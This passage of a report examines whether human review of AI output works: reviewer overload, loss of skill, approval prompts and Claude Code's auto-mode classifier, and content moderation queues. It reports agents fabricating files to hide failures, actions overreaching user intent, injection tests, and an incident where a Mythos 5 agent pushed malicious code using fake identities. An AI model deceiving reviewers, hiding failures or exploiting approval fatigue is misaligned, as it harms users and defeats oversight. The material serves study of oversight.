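Penalties for disagreeing also push reviewers towards approval, though this claim rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Suppose a reviewer thinks an item has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Refusing it will probably delay good work and may mean writing a report or facing an annoyed colleague. Approving it will probably cause no trouble, and any trouble may come months later and affect someone else. If the possible harm is serious enough, the reviewer should still refuse, but most of that harm would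 fall on others, while the reviewer would face the consequences of refusing.

Sometimes the screen has no button for what the reviewer wants to do. The rater who noticed invented sources had nowhere to report them, and a moderator in a first-pass queue may be unable to ban an account. If the only alternative to "approve" is to cancel an entire job, a user who objects to one small detail may approve the job and hope to fix the detail afterward. A console that loads the next item immediately and doesn't let the reviewer go back also removes the moment in which Fleck and Mitroff's participants noticed their mistakes.

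Reviewers who lack information often rely on whatever else is on the screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts are reasonable when the signs are reliable, but the agent writes the plan and the citations itself, and some agents have fabricated files to hide failures.

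### Too little time

A queue can also defeat attentive, well-informed people by its size. Suppose that 10,000 items arrive each day and each needs 90 seconds:

10,000 × 90 seconds = 900,000 seconds = 250 hours

Ten reviewers with six productive hours each have 60 hours in total, or 21.6 seconds per item. The company would need about 42 reviewers to give each item its 90 seconds.

Ninety seconds is a realistic time for reviewing a short document. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), people took about 86 seconds per record to decide whether it belonged in a literature review, not counting about three hours of meetings and practice. The English mammography experts were faster, with a median of 36 seconds per woman, but they were specialists who had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and even they would have struggled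 with 21.6 seconds.

The ten reviewers could examine 2,400 items properly and leave 7,600 alone, or glance at all 10,000. Suppose 1 percent of items are wrong and a proper examination catches 80 percent of errors. Properly examining 2,400 randomly chosen items would catch about 19 of the 100 errors. Glancing at everything would do better if it caught more than 19 percent of them, which is quite possible when errors are obvious. Glancing would also let the company report that a person had reviewed every item, so companies may prefer it even where it catches fewer errors.

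### When does review become nominal?

Naito turns this arithmetic into a general argument. Let V be the number of items that arrive in a period, L the time a reviewer needs for each one and C the total time reviewers have. Proper review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

In the example, reviewers need 250 hours (V × L) but have 60 (C), or 24 percent of that time. Naito argues that if this shortage persists, review becomes nominal, meaning that reviewers still approve items but leave some unexamined or examine all of them less thoroughly.

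A shortage of review time can be hard to notice because overworked reviewers report fewer errors. If V is the number of outputs reviewed, p the share that contain errors, and d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, then reviewers find V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). With 100 errors a day and a hit rate (d) of 80 percent, they find 80 and miss 20. If overwork reduces the hit rate to 20 percent, they find 20 and miss 80. A manager who sees only the reported errors might conclude that the system has become four times more reliable.

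Hiring helps for a limited time if the workload grows by a percentage each year while the staff grows by a fixed number. Let s be the reviewers' capacity divided by the initial workload, g the workload's yearly growth rate and a the yearly growth in capacity as a fraction of its starting level. The workload catches up after t years, when

(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

If capacity doesn't grow at all, this becomes t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g). An office with twice the capacity it needs, facing growth of 30 percent a year, runs out of spare capacity after 2.6 years. Doubling its staff adds another 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95 percent of the work adds 11.4. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains. Hiring can keep up indefinitely only if staff grows by at least the same percentage every year.

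The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on continued growth. Naito notes that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that researchers who adopted language models posted between 23.7 and 89.3 percent more preprints. These are single jumps, and Naito acknowledges that converting the preprint figures to yearly growth requires an assumption. Nobody has measured whether the time needed per item is also growing.

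The argument is also limited to work where mistakes can do severe harm, no mechanical test can settle what is correct, people or organizations are held responsible for errors, and anyone may submit material for review. Naito's examples are patent examination, court filings and academic peer review. The argument doesn't cover a hospital with a fixed staff and caseload, or probably a programmer with one agent, who can give the agent less to do. Moderation of seriously harmful social media posts comes closer, because almost anyone can post.

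Naito proposes limiting the work that reaches reviewers without judging its quality. Software would score each submission by comparing things it can count, such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application, with those in a typical submission. The office would cap the hours its reviewers spend each week. People could still send in unusually large submissions or exceed their allowance, but each extra submission would take some of a verified person's time. In one version, that person waits at an office for two hours multiplied by a factor that rises with the score, so a factor of eight means a 16-hour wait. Naito offers this version only to show that the requirements can be met together, and doesn't recommend it, partly because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away.

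The cap guarantees that reviewers never have to work faster than they can review properly. Excess work waits in a queue that may be long but is visible to everyone. Limiting only the number of submissions would work less well, because applicants could use AI to make each one longer.

Naito tested the design in a simulation with assumed growth rates. It lasted longer than added supervision alone in 91.2 percent of runs, with a median gain of three years. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs. By the twentieth year, more than 90 percent of the demand typically exceeded capacity whichever approach the office took. As Naito says, the design delays the overload, but even that result depends on the simulation's assumptions until an institution tries the design.

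An alternative is to let AI do some of the checking. Naito correctly notes that people must then verify the AI checker too, but this can take less work than reviewing every case themselves. An organization can test the checker on a sample of cases with known answers, then use it on thousands of others. How well this works depends on how closely the sample resembles the later cases.

### Losing the skill to check

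Having enough time would still not help a reviewer who no longer knows how to do the work. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to monitor a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways. The more the machine does, the less practice they get and the less they know about its current state, so they are poorly prepared to step in when needed.

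Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, under the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer." Within a session, an agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its user can follow them, and the user loses track of what it is doing. Over months, a programmer who writes little code may become worse at judging code. Beginners may never learn to judge it. Experts are also vulnerable when they work slightly outside their field, for example when they use an agent to program in an unfamiliar language.

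Mitchell and her coauthors also describe a loop that could make matters worse. A tired user approves an agent's plan because it reads smoothly. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the next version on it. That version produces plans that are even easier to approve, so users examine them even less. The steps are plausible, since developers do train models on human feedback, but they call the loop "potential" and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

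Other researchers have made some measurements relevant to other parts of the argument. A 2025 study across several medical centers reported that doctors may lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. It was observational, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed. Another study recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity among those who used a language model, but this is far from showing that they would miss a dangerous command. For programmers, the evidence is mostly interviews and personal accounts, such as those of developers who say they feel distant from the code they must review.

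One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her coauthors answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen. Authorizing actions is harder, but practice might still improve people's judgment of agents.

The slogan also overstates the evidence. Doctors who use AI in colonoscopies hand over part of a task they used to do alone, so any loss of skill may come from having less practice. The mammography experts spent their days checking images and did not get worse over a long session, but they were also practicing the skill they needed. Comparing programmers who only review an agent's code with programmers who also write some themselves would help separate the effect of overseeing from the effect of lost practice.

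## Do approval clicks catch dangerous actions by AI agents?

In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, software testers answering an agent's permission prompts stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. Anthropic published the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to explain why a classifier would now make most of the decisions its coding agent used to leave to users. Many users had already found ways to see fewer prompts.

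### Allow rules, bypass mode and auto mode

Users can write their own allow rules, like the one that "don't ask again" saves for "npm test". That rule is narrow, but one that allows every command beginning with "python" is very broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also says that 5 percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

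Bypass mode turns off all the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in it, and 62 percent of users had tried it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A project's settings file cannot turn on bypass mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so a downloaded project can't use that file to remove the checks on itself.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the approval prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command was "python3 setup.py", which, like "npm test", doesn't show what code it will run. These reports can't show how risky either practice is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

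Carefully written rules may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, in which some actions went beyond what the user wanted. Those who wrote their own policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points fewer of these actions than those who reviewed actions one at a time. Only 16 people in that comparison wrote policies, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. In the full study, which added more policy writers, the policy writers approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions (67 percent) that the agent asked them about.

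Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and described how it sorts actions in an engineering post that month. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project without approval, because the user can review the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier unless a narrow allow rule covers them. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

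The classifier's fast first stage allows or blocks each action, leaning toward blocking. Only the blocked actions go to a slower second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. They don't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead the classifier, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting approval prompts again.

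### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. The classifier judged the same commands.

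The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier allowed six of the commands that the testers blocked, so both blocked the other 137. That leaves 937 − 137 = 800 commands that only the classifier blocked and 1,053 − 137 − 6 − 800 = 110 that neither blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
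| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had both the classifier and the tester check each command, and let either one block it, they would stop 943 commands, while the classifier alone would stop 937. Together they would have a hit rate of 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone and 13.6 percent for the tester alone.

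A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier. They would have stopped about 16 at the 13.6 percent rate they achieved across all dangerous commands. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Earlier evidence for habituation to permission prompts lacked this comparison. The drop is still not quite conclusive evidence of habituation, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when that command appeared. If the timing wasn't random,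 the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

### What the experiment leaves open

The testers were working in a disposable environment, so they may have read prompts less carefully than a developer whose own database is at stake. But they also knew they were being watched, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier than it is at work.

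One survey suggests that working on their own code may not make people careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The figure was 67 percent among the less careful reviewers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people reported more unexamined approvals than the rest for six of the seven types of action. So did developers who knew of security incidents involving agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample does not represent developers in general, but the results give no sign that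 higher stakes lead developers to look more closely.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results also don't show whether a seventh of the testers read every prompt or all of them read only some, about one in seven. In the first case, a company could assign approvals to the careful people.

People can certainly do better than 13.6 percent. In the experiment on permission policies, participants who approved actions one at a time each faced seven overreaching actions, and together they blocked 142 of 238, or 60 percent. These participants only had to supervise an agent, while Anthropic's testers also had coding to do. They also saw bad actions much more often than the testers did. Both differences should help, the second because people easily miss rare targets. Even under these easier conditions, participants approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions.

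A larger gap in Anthropic's account is that its August results include no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. That rate matters because a program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones and been useless. Anthropic's March post does give a false-alarm rate for the classifier, based on 10,000 real actions in employees' sessions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
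|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Both stages | 0.4 percent | 17 percent |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The second column covers only 52 actions, in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted while trying to finish a task, so the 17 percent is about nine misses. The classifier may have changed between March and August. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, also attacked it with invented cases, and its miss rate on those fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

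Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a hit rate of 89 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the classifier would stop about nine of the ten and block about 40 harmless actions. A user with the testers' hit rate would stop one or two of the ten. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3 percent of prompts, which would come to 300 refusals if every action produced a prompt. Most of the refused commands would be harmless, but the refusals wouldn't necessarily be mistakes, because users also answer "No" to tell an agent to do something differently.

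The classifier's 89 percent comes from commands that were obviously dangerous. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested approvers on commands that looked safe but weren't. For example, a command to clear out old build files may also delete the source code if the project is configured that way. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a harmful tool, and paired each with a task in which the same command ran a harmless one. Without an approval step, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7 percent under auto mode. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own version might do better, but any approver that sees only the command can't tell the dangerous task from the harmless one.

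They then had software run each command in an isolated copy of the project and give the approver a short report of what changed before the approver decided. Harm fell to 6.9 percent in the same agent program, and the approver blocked only 2 percent of the harmless twins. Ordinary prompts don't include such a report, so some approvals that look careless happen because the user lacks information, and a more attentive user would still approve the command.

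### Why do users reject so many plans?

Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with the 93 percent Anthropic reported in March, but they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic thinks this gap suggests that users examine plans but approve prompts by reflex. That may well be right, but the two rates would differ considerably even if users read everything with equal care.

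A plan contains many steps, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting the plan is

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

In practice, objections are not independent and plans vary in length, but size alone could still produce a gap as large as the one Anthropic found.

Plans also show users the problems they most often object to. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. Sixty-five percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54 percent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 percent said it was about to run a risky command. A misunderstanding is much easier to see in a plan than in a single command, which may look sensible even when the agent has misunderstood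 the task.

Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the agent hasn't started yet and the user can ask for a better one, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, recommends that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Without that distinction, a user who dislikes the approach may approve the next command anyway and raise the objection later.

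People who ask for a plan may also be more careful, or have harder tasks, than people who don't. The rejection figures don't show whether the cause is one of these differences or inattention. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence that users overlook danger, because every approval in it was a mistake.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

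This comparison is observational because users picked their own mode, and they may keep manual approval for work that could cause serious damage. Anthropic recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if people and the classifier were equally good at preventing them.

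The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the software flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. The result fits the experiment but would not be convincing on its own.

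### A malicious change that people refused

People did stop a dangerous agent in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them open internet access and switched off their developers' filters against such attacks, conditions that don't apply to the public versions. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source program and used fake identities to push for it to be accepted. The program's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic later called the episode "a serious failure of alignment," according to Constantin's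 *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026).

AISI credits the maintainer with catching the malicious code, but Reuters (2026) found that the warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was looking for open-source projects to improve his résumé. Two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted that he was wrong, and he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). This convinced him that the code was malicious, and the maintainer eventually agreed.

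Demir had several advantages over a programmer at a permission prompt. He could read the code and watch what it did, while a prompt may show only the command that starts it. He had time to do this because GitHub, the site that hosts the program, doesn't run checks on a newcomer's first change until a maintainer approves them, as Red Sky Alliance points out. The proposal also came from a stranger, whereas a programmer may have already seen the same tool be right dozens of times that day. Demir and the maintainer lost almost nothing by refusing the proposal, but a programmer who refuses a command delays their own work.

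The case also involved two people, whereas most programmers answer their agent's prompts alone. The maintainer decided after reading a specific warning, and nobody can know whether he would have noticed the code without it.

The incident also shows that an agent's arguments can sway a reviewer who has already found the evidence. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier for this reason, but a user at an approval prompt normally sees the agent's description of the command alongside the command.

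This case shows that a review step can stop a capable and deceptive agent when the reviewer can investigate and has no reason to hurry. But we can't estimate from one refusal how often reviewers catch dangerous actions, and this one depended on an unemployed student happening to look at the right page. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

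### What users still oversee in auto mode

The user's instructions now partly replace clicks on the "Yes" button, because the classifier uses them to decide what the user has permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier can therefore treat a vague request as permission for more than the user meant, and the user gets no later prompt that would let them catch the mistake.

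Users can also set limits in advance by telling the classifier which servers and accounts to trust and adding actions it must never allow. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid certain deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

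How closely users watch an agent seems to change with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that in Anthropic's earlier study of millions of interactions, experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, new users approved actions automatically in 20 percent of sessions and the most experienced users in over 40 percent, while the interruption rate rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users may have learned when an agent needs attention, and they may also give it longer tasks, in which more can go wrong. Either way, they have to be looking at the screen to know when to interrupt, and one attraction of auto mode is that they don't need to look. The engineer at Nuro who spoke to Vorwerck runs three or four sessions at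 once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

The remaining option is to review the agent's finished work. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produce. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never in a way that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more defects in some tasks than in others.

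Even a perfect code review would miss actions that leave no trace in the code, such as sending a password to an outside server. Users would have to look for those actions in a record of what the agent did, but only 20 percent of the surveyed developers said they logged or audited agent actions.

A different arrangement would send blocked actions to a person, who would see far fewer prompts. At the rates in the earlier example, about nine of the 49 blocked actions would be dangerous, or 18 percent, compared with 0.1 percent of all actions. The engineer at Nuro had built something similar, in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and passed anything sensitive to a person. He dropped it when auto mode arrived. In auto mode, a blocked action usually goes back to the agent, so the user mostly hears about it only if the agent keeps getting blocked or asks the user.

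Wu, Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer, but by default the reviewer examines only requests that reach outside the project's workspace. Within the workspace, Codex relies on isolation to limit damage.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read. The attacks succeeded against Codex in 19 percent of attempts with full access and 5.8 percent with its automatic reviewer on, so the reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent did when the same models ran with no approval step. Nearly all the attacks failed without auto mode, so it had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

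Many agents still ask a person to approve their actions, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what their prompts show. By default, ChatGPT Actions, which lets the chatbot use outside services, and the agent Manus ask for permission with almost no context. Google's Gemini CLI explains why an action might be risky when it asks for wider permissions, and the coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan. The most common prompt in real products is a single line with the raw command. Anthropic, meanwhile, is extending automated approval beyond programming. In late October 2026, it began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. Many of these subscribers presumably could not have judged a shell command even if they had read it carefully.

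## Do content moderators check the systems that fill their queues?

A content moderator sees less of the system than a programmer at a permission prompt. The programmer started the agent and knows what it is supposed to do. The moderator reviews posts that software has picked out of millions, and can't tell from the queue whether the software picked the right ones.

### From score to appeal

Suppose someone writes "you're dead tomorrow" under a photo of a football team. A classifier gives the comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a threat. The platform might automatically remove comments that score above 0.95, leave up those below 0.5 and queue the rest for human moderators (these thresholds are invented). Software then ranks the queue. User reports can also add posts to the queue, but they no longer guarantee that a person will look. Meta says its reviewers used to spend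 most of their time on user reports, many of them about harmless posts, and that software now settles some reports by itself.

The moderator has no say in the score, the thresholds or the ranking. They can first correct the classifier when they make a decision, by pressing "Ignore", which cancels only that flag. The platform may later use that decision as a training label, but the moderator doesn't control whether it does.

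A quality team then checks the moderator's work, not the classifier's, by comparing a sample of decisions with the answers it thinks the policy requires. If the comment is removed, its author can appeal, and a second reviewer can restore it. A moderator can therefore correct the classifier at the first decision and on appeal, but each correction affects only one post. To change how the classifier treats the next football comment, someone has to count the corrections and be able to get the model changed.

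### Posts that nobody flagged

Leaving automatic removals aside, a platform can remove only the harmful posts that reach a moderator:

share of harmful posts removed = share that reach a moderator × moderators' hit rate

If 30 percent of harmful posts reach the queue and moderators remove 90 percent of those, the platform removes 27 percent of all harmful posts. Perfect moderators would raise that to only 30 percent. Their decisions show how many flags were wrong, but don't cover the 70 percent of harmful posts that nobody flagged.

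Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured how much unsafe content moderation missed on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. They read 1,000 randomly chosen posts from 2025 and judged 27 of them unsafe under Bluesky's policies. Bluesky's mixture of software and human moderators had caught 12 percent of the unsafe posts. Every post it had labeled in that sample was unsafe, so anyone who checked only the labeled posts would have found no errors.

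The researchers also picked 1,000 unlabeled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had labeled, and judged 34.6 percent of them unsafe. The 12 percent figure is rough because it rests on 27 posts, and the researchers judged posts by their own reading of the policy. They couldn't tell whether moderators had never seen the missed posts or had seen them and left them unlabeled.

A platform can look for such misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged posts. At Bluesky's rate, they would read about 40 posts for each unsafe one they found. Moderators with a quota of queued items have no time for this.

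### Nineteen seconds an item

In *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India at length about how they make decisions, and watched moderators at work over shared screens. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds per item without breaks. Their employers also expected at least 95 percent accuracy.

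*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) describes an audio moderator whose tool required four steps to make a post less visible but only two to remove it or end a live stream. To keep her pace, she skipped items flagged for reduced visibility. Some of these, such as accounts impersonating other people, stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. The university adds that on some platforms moderators were more likely to remove such posts because removal was quicker.

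Another moderator worked with software that highlighted suspicious words in yellow. Her supervisor told her to make sure none of them remained on the profile. The researchers watched her delete them without considering the context, so a program that deleted every highlighted word would have produced the same result.

Moderators also reduced long guidelines to short personal lists of clear violations. This is sensible when they have 19 seconds per item, but the lists leave out the ambiguous posts that are the main reason for employing people.

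Sixteen interviews can't show how common these habits are, and the researchers didn't measure how many harmful posts the moderators missed. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews with moderators and others in the Indian industry, supports their account of the pace. It describes moderators making decisions within a few seconds while having to meet targets for both quality and quantity.

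### What an accuracy target rewards

An accuracy score is usually the share of audited decisions that match the auditor's answer. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in a shift can make 75 mistakes and still meet a 95 percent target. In a simple score, missing a death threat has the same effect as wrongly deleting a joke.

The target can also reward moderators for not looking at the items. If only 4 percent of items break the rules, a moderator who presses "Ignore" every time will score 96 percent and pass, unless the auditor scores harmful and harmless items separately.

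For some kinds of post, even careful people rarely agree 95 percent of the time. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people acted as moderators of comments on a fictional news site, and their accuracy on hate speech was between 75 and 80 percent. Professionals may well do better, but one who has to reach 95 percent on such material has a strong incentive to learn how the auditors read the rules.

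Up to a point, the platform should want this, because users deserve the same treatment whoever reviews their posts. But it becomes a problem when the rule or the auditor is wrong. Suppose a classifier flags a harmless slang word as a slur and the official guidance also lists it as one. A moderator who knows the word is harmless and presses "Ignore" loses marks. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure, so an audit can miss errors that all of them make.

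### Forty-five flags and two opposite answers

In May 2023, a small news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician telling parliament that the country would not heal until public officials, himself included, were "hanged." He compared this to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile. The Oversight Board, a separate body that can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts, describes the case in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024).

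Between June and September, Meta's software flagged the video 45 times, and ordinary reviewers looked at two of the resulting reports. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second decided that the video broke the rule against inciting violence. The outlet was in Meta's cross-check program, which gives posts from certain accounts an extra review, so the video stayed up while Meta's policy and subject experts considered it. They found no violation, and the Board agreed.

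There were two ways to reach that answer. The first was to apply an exception in Meta's internal guidelines, which allowed threats in posts that report on them to inform the public. A routine reviewer could have done this by noticing that a news outlet had posted the speech with a caption that didn't endorse it. The second was to recognize the threat as rhetoric, which takes some knowledge of Pakistani politics. The Board consulted language and culture experts on this point. Meta told the Board that only its expert teams had judged the speech to be rhetorical, and that reviewers working at scale find such distinctions difficult.

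The video seems to have reached the experts because of who posted it. Nothing in the Board's account suggests that the two reviewers' disagreement would have been enough to send it there. If an ordinary user had posted the same video, Meta would probably have removed it after the second review, and the user would have had to appeal. Most posts also get only one reviewer, so there is no disagreement to notice. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, uses the case to argue that how platforms combine people and software matters for human rights.

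### How many moderators would be enough?

A platform could hire enough people to give each post more time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many that would take for hate speech. The researchers sampled 540,000 tweets from all those posted publicly during 24 hours in September 2022. The sample covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three trained native speakers labeled each tweet.

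Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online, and they were no more likely to have disappeared than other tweets. Users may have deleted some of the missing ones themselves. Only 9.2 percent had gone because Twitter suspended the account. Twitter removed scams much more often. The researchers couldn't see Twitter's queues, so the low removal rate may mean that moderators never saw the hateful tweets or saw them and did nothing.

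The researchers then simulated a queue. Software scores each tweet for hatefulness and raises its rank if it attracts likes, replies and shares in its first ten minutes. Moderators start at the top and work down until they run out of time:

tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

In the main version, each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators review every tweet. A thousand moderators can cover about 267,000 tweets a day. Each tweet gets 108 seconds of review time in total, more than five times what the moderators in India could give an item.

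With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, this queue would prevent an average of 24.5 percent of people's engagement with hateful tweets. The benefit would be substantial in English, French and German and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80 percent across all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators, or 7,222 if only one person reviewed each tweet.

The number of moderators needed differs greatly by language. Roughly 1,000 are enough for a high level of protection in German, while Arabic needs at least ten times as many. The study's costs and wages imply that about 1,100 moderators could prevent 80 percent of engagement with English hate speech, even though English had about four times as many tweets as Arabic. These differences arise partly because the software is worse at ranking hateful tweets in some languages, so moderators have to read further down the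 list to find them.

Ranking helps because a few tweets do most of the harm. About 11 percent of hateful tweets attracted 80 percent of the early engagement, and two-thirds of hateful tweets attracted none. Half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent by score, and the rest were scattered below that, where few moderators would look. In the random samples, only 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, so someone reading 100 random tweets an hour would find a hateful one about every three and a half hours.

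The simulation assumes that moderators recognize every hateful tweet they read and remove it in time. If they caught only 80 percent of these tweets, the 80 percent reduction would shrink to 64 percent. The cost is also uncertain, because it is 2.9 percent of Twitter's yearly revenue in the paper's main text but 7.9 percent in its supplementary tables. The higher figure would contradict the argument that moderation would cost less than a fine, since the maximum fine under EU law is 6 percent of revenue.

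### What platforms must report in the EU

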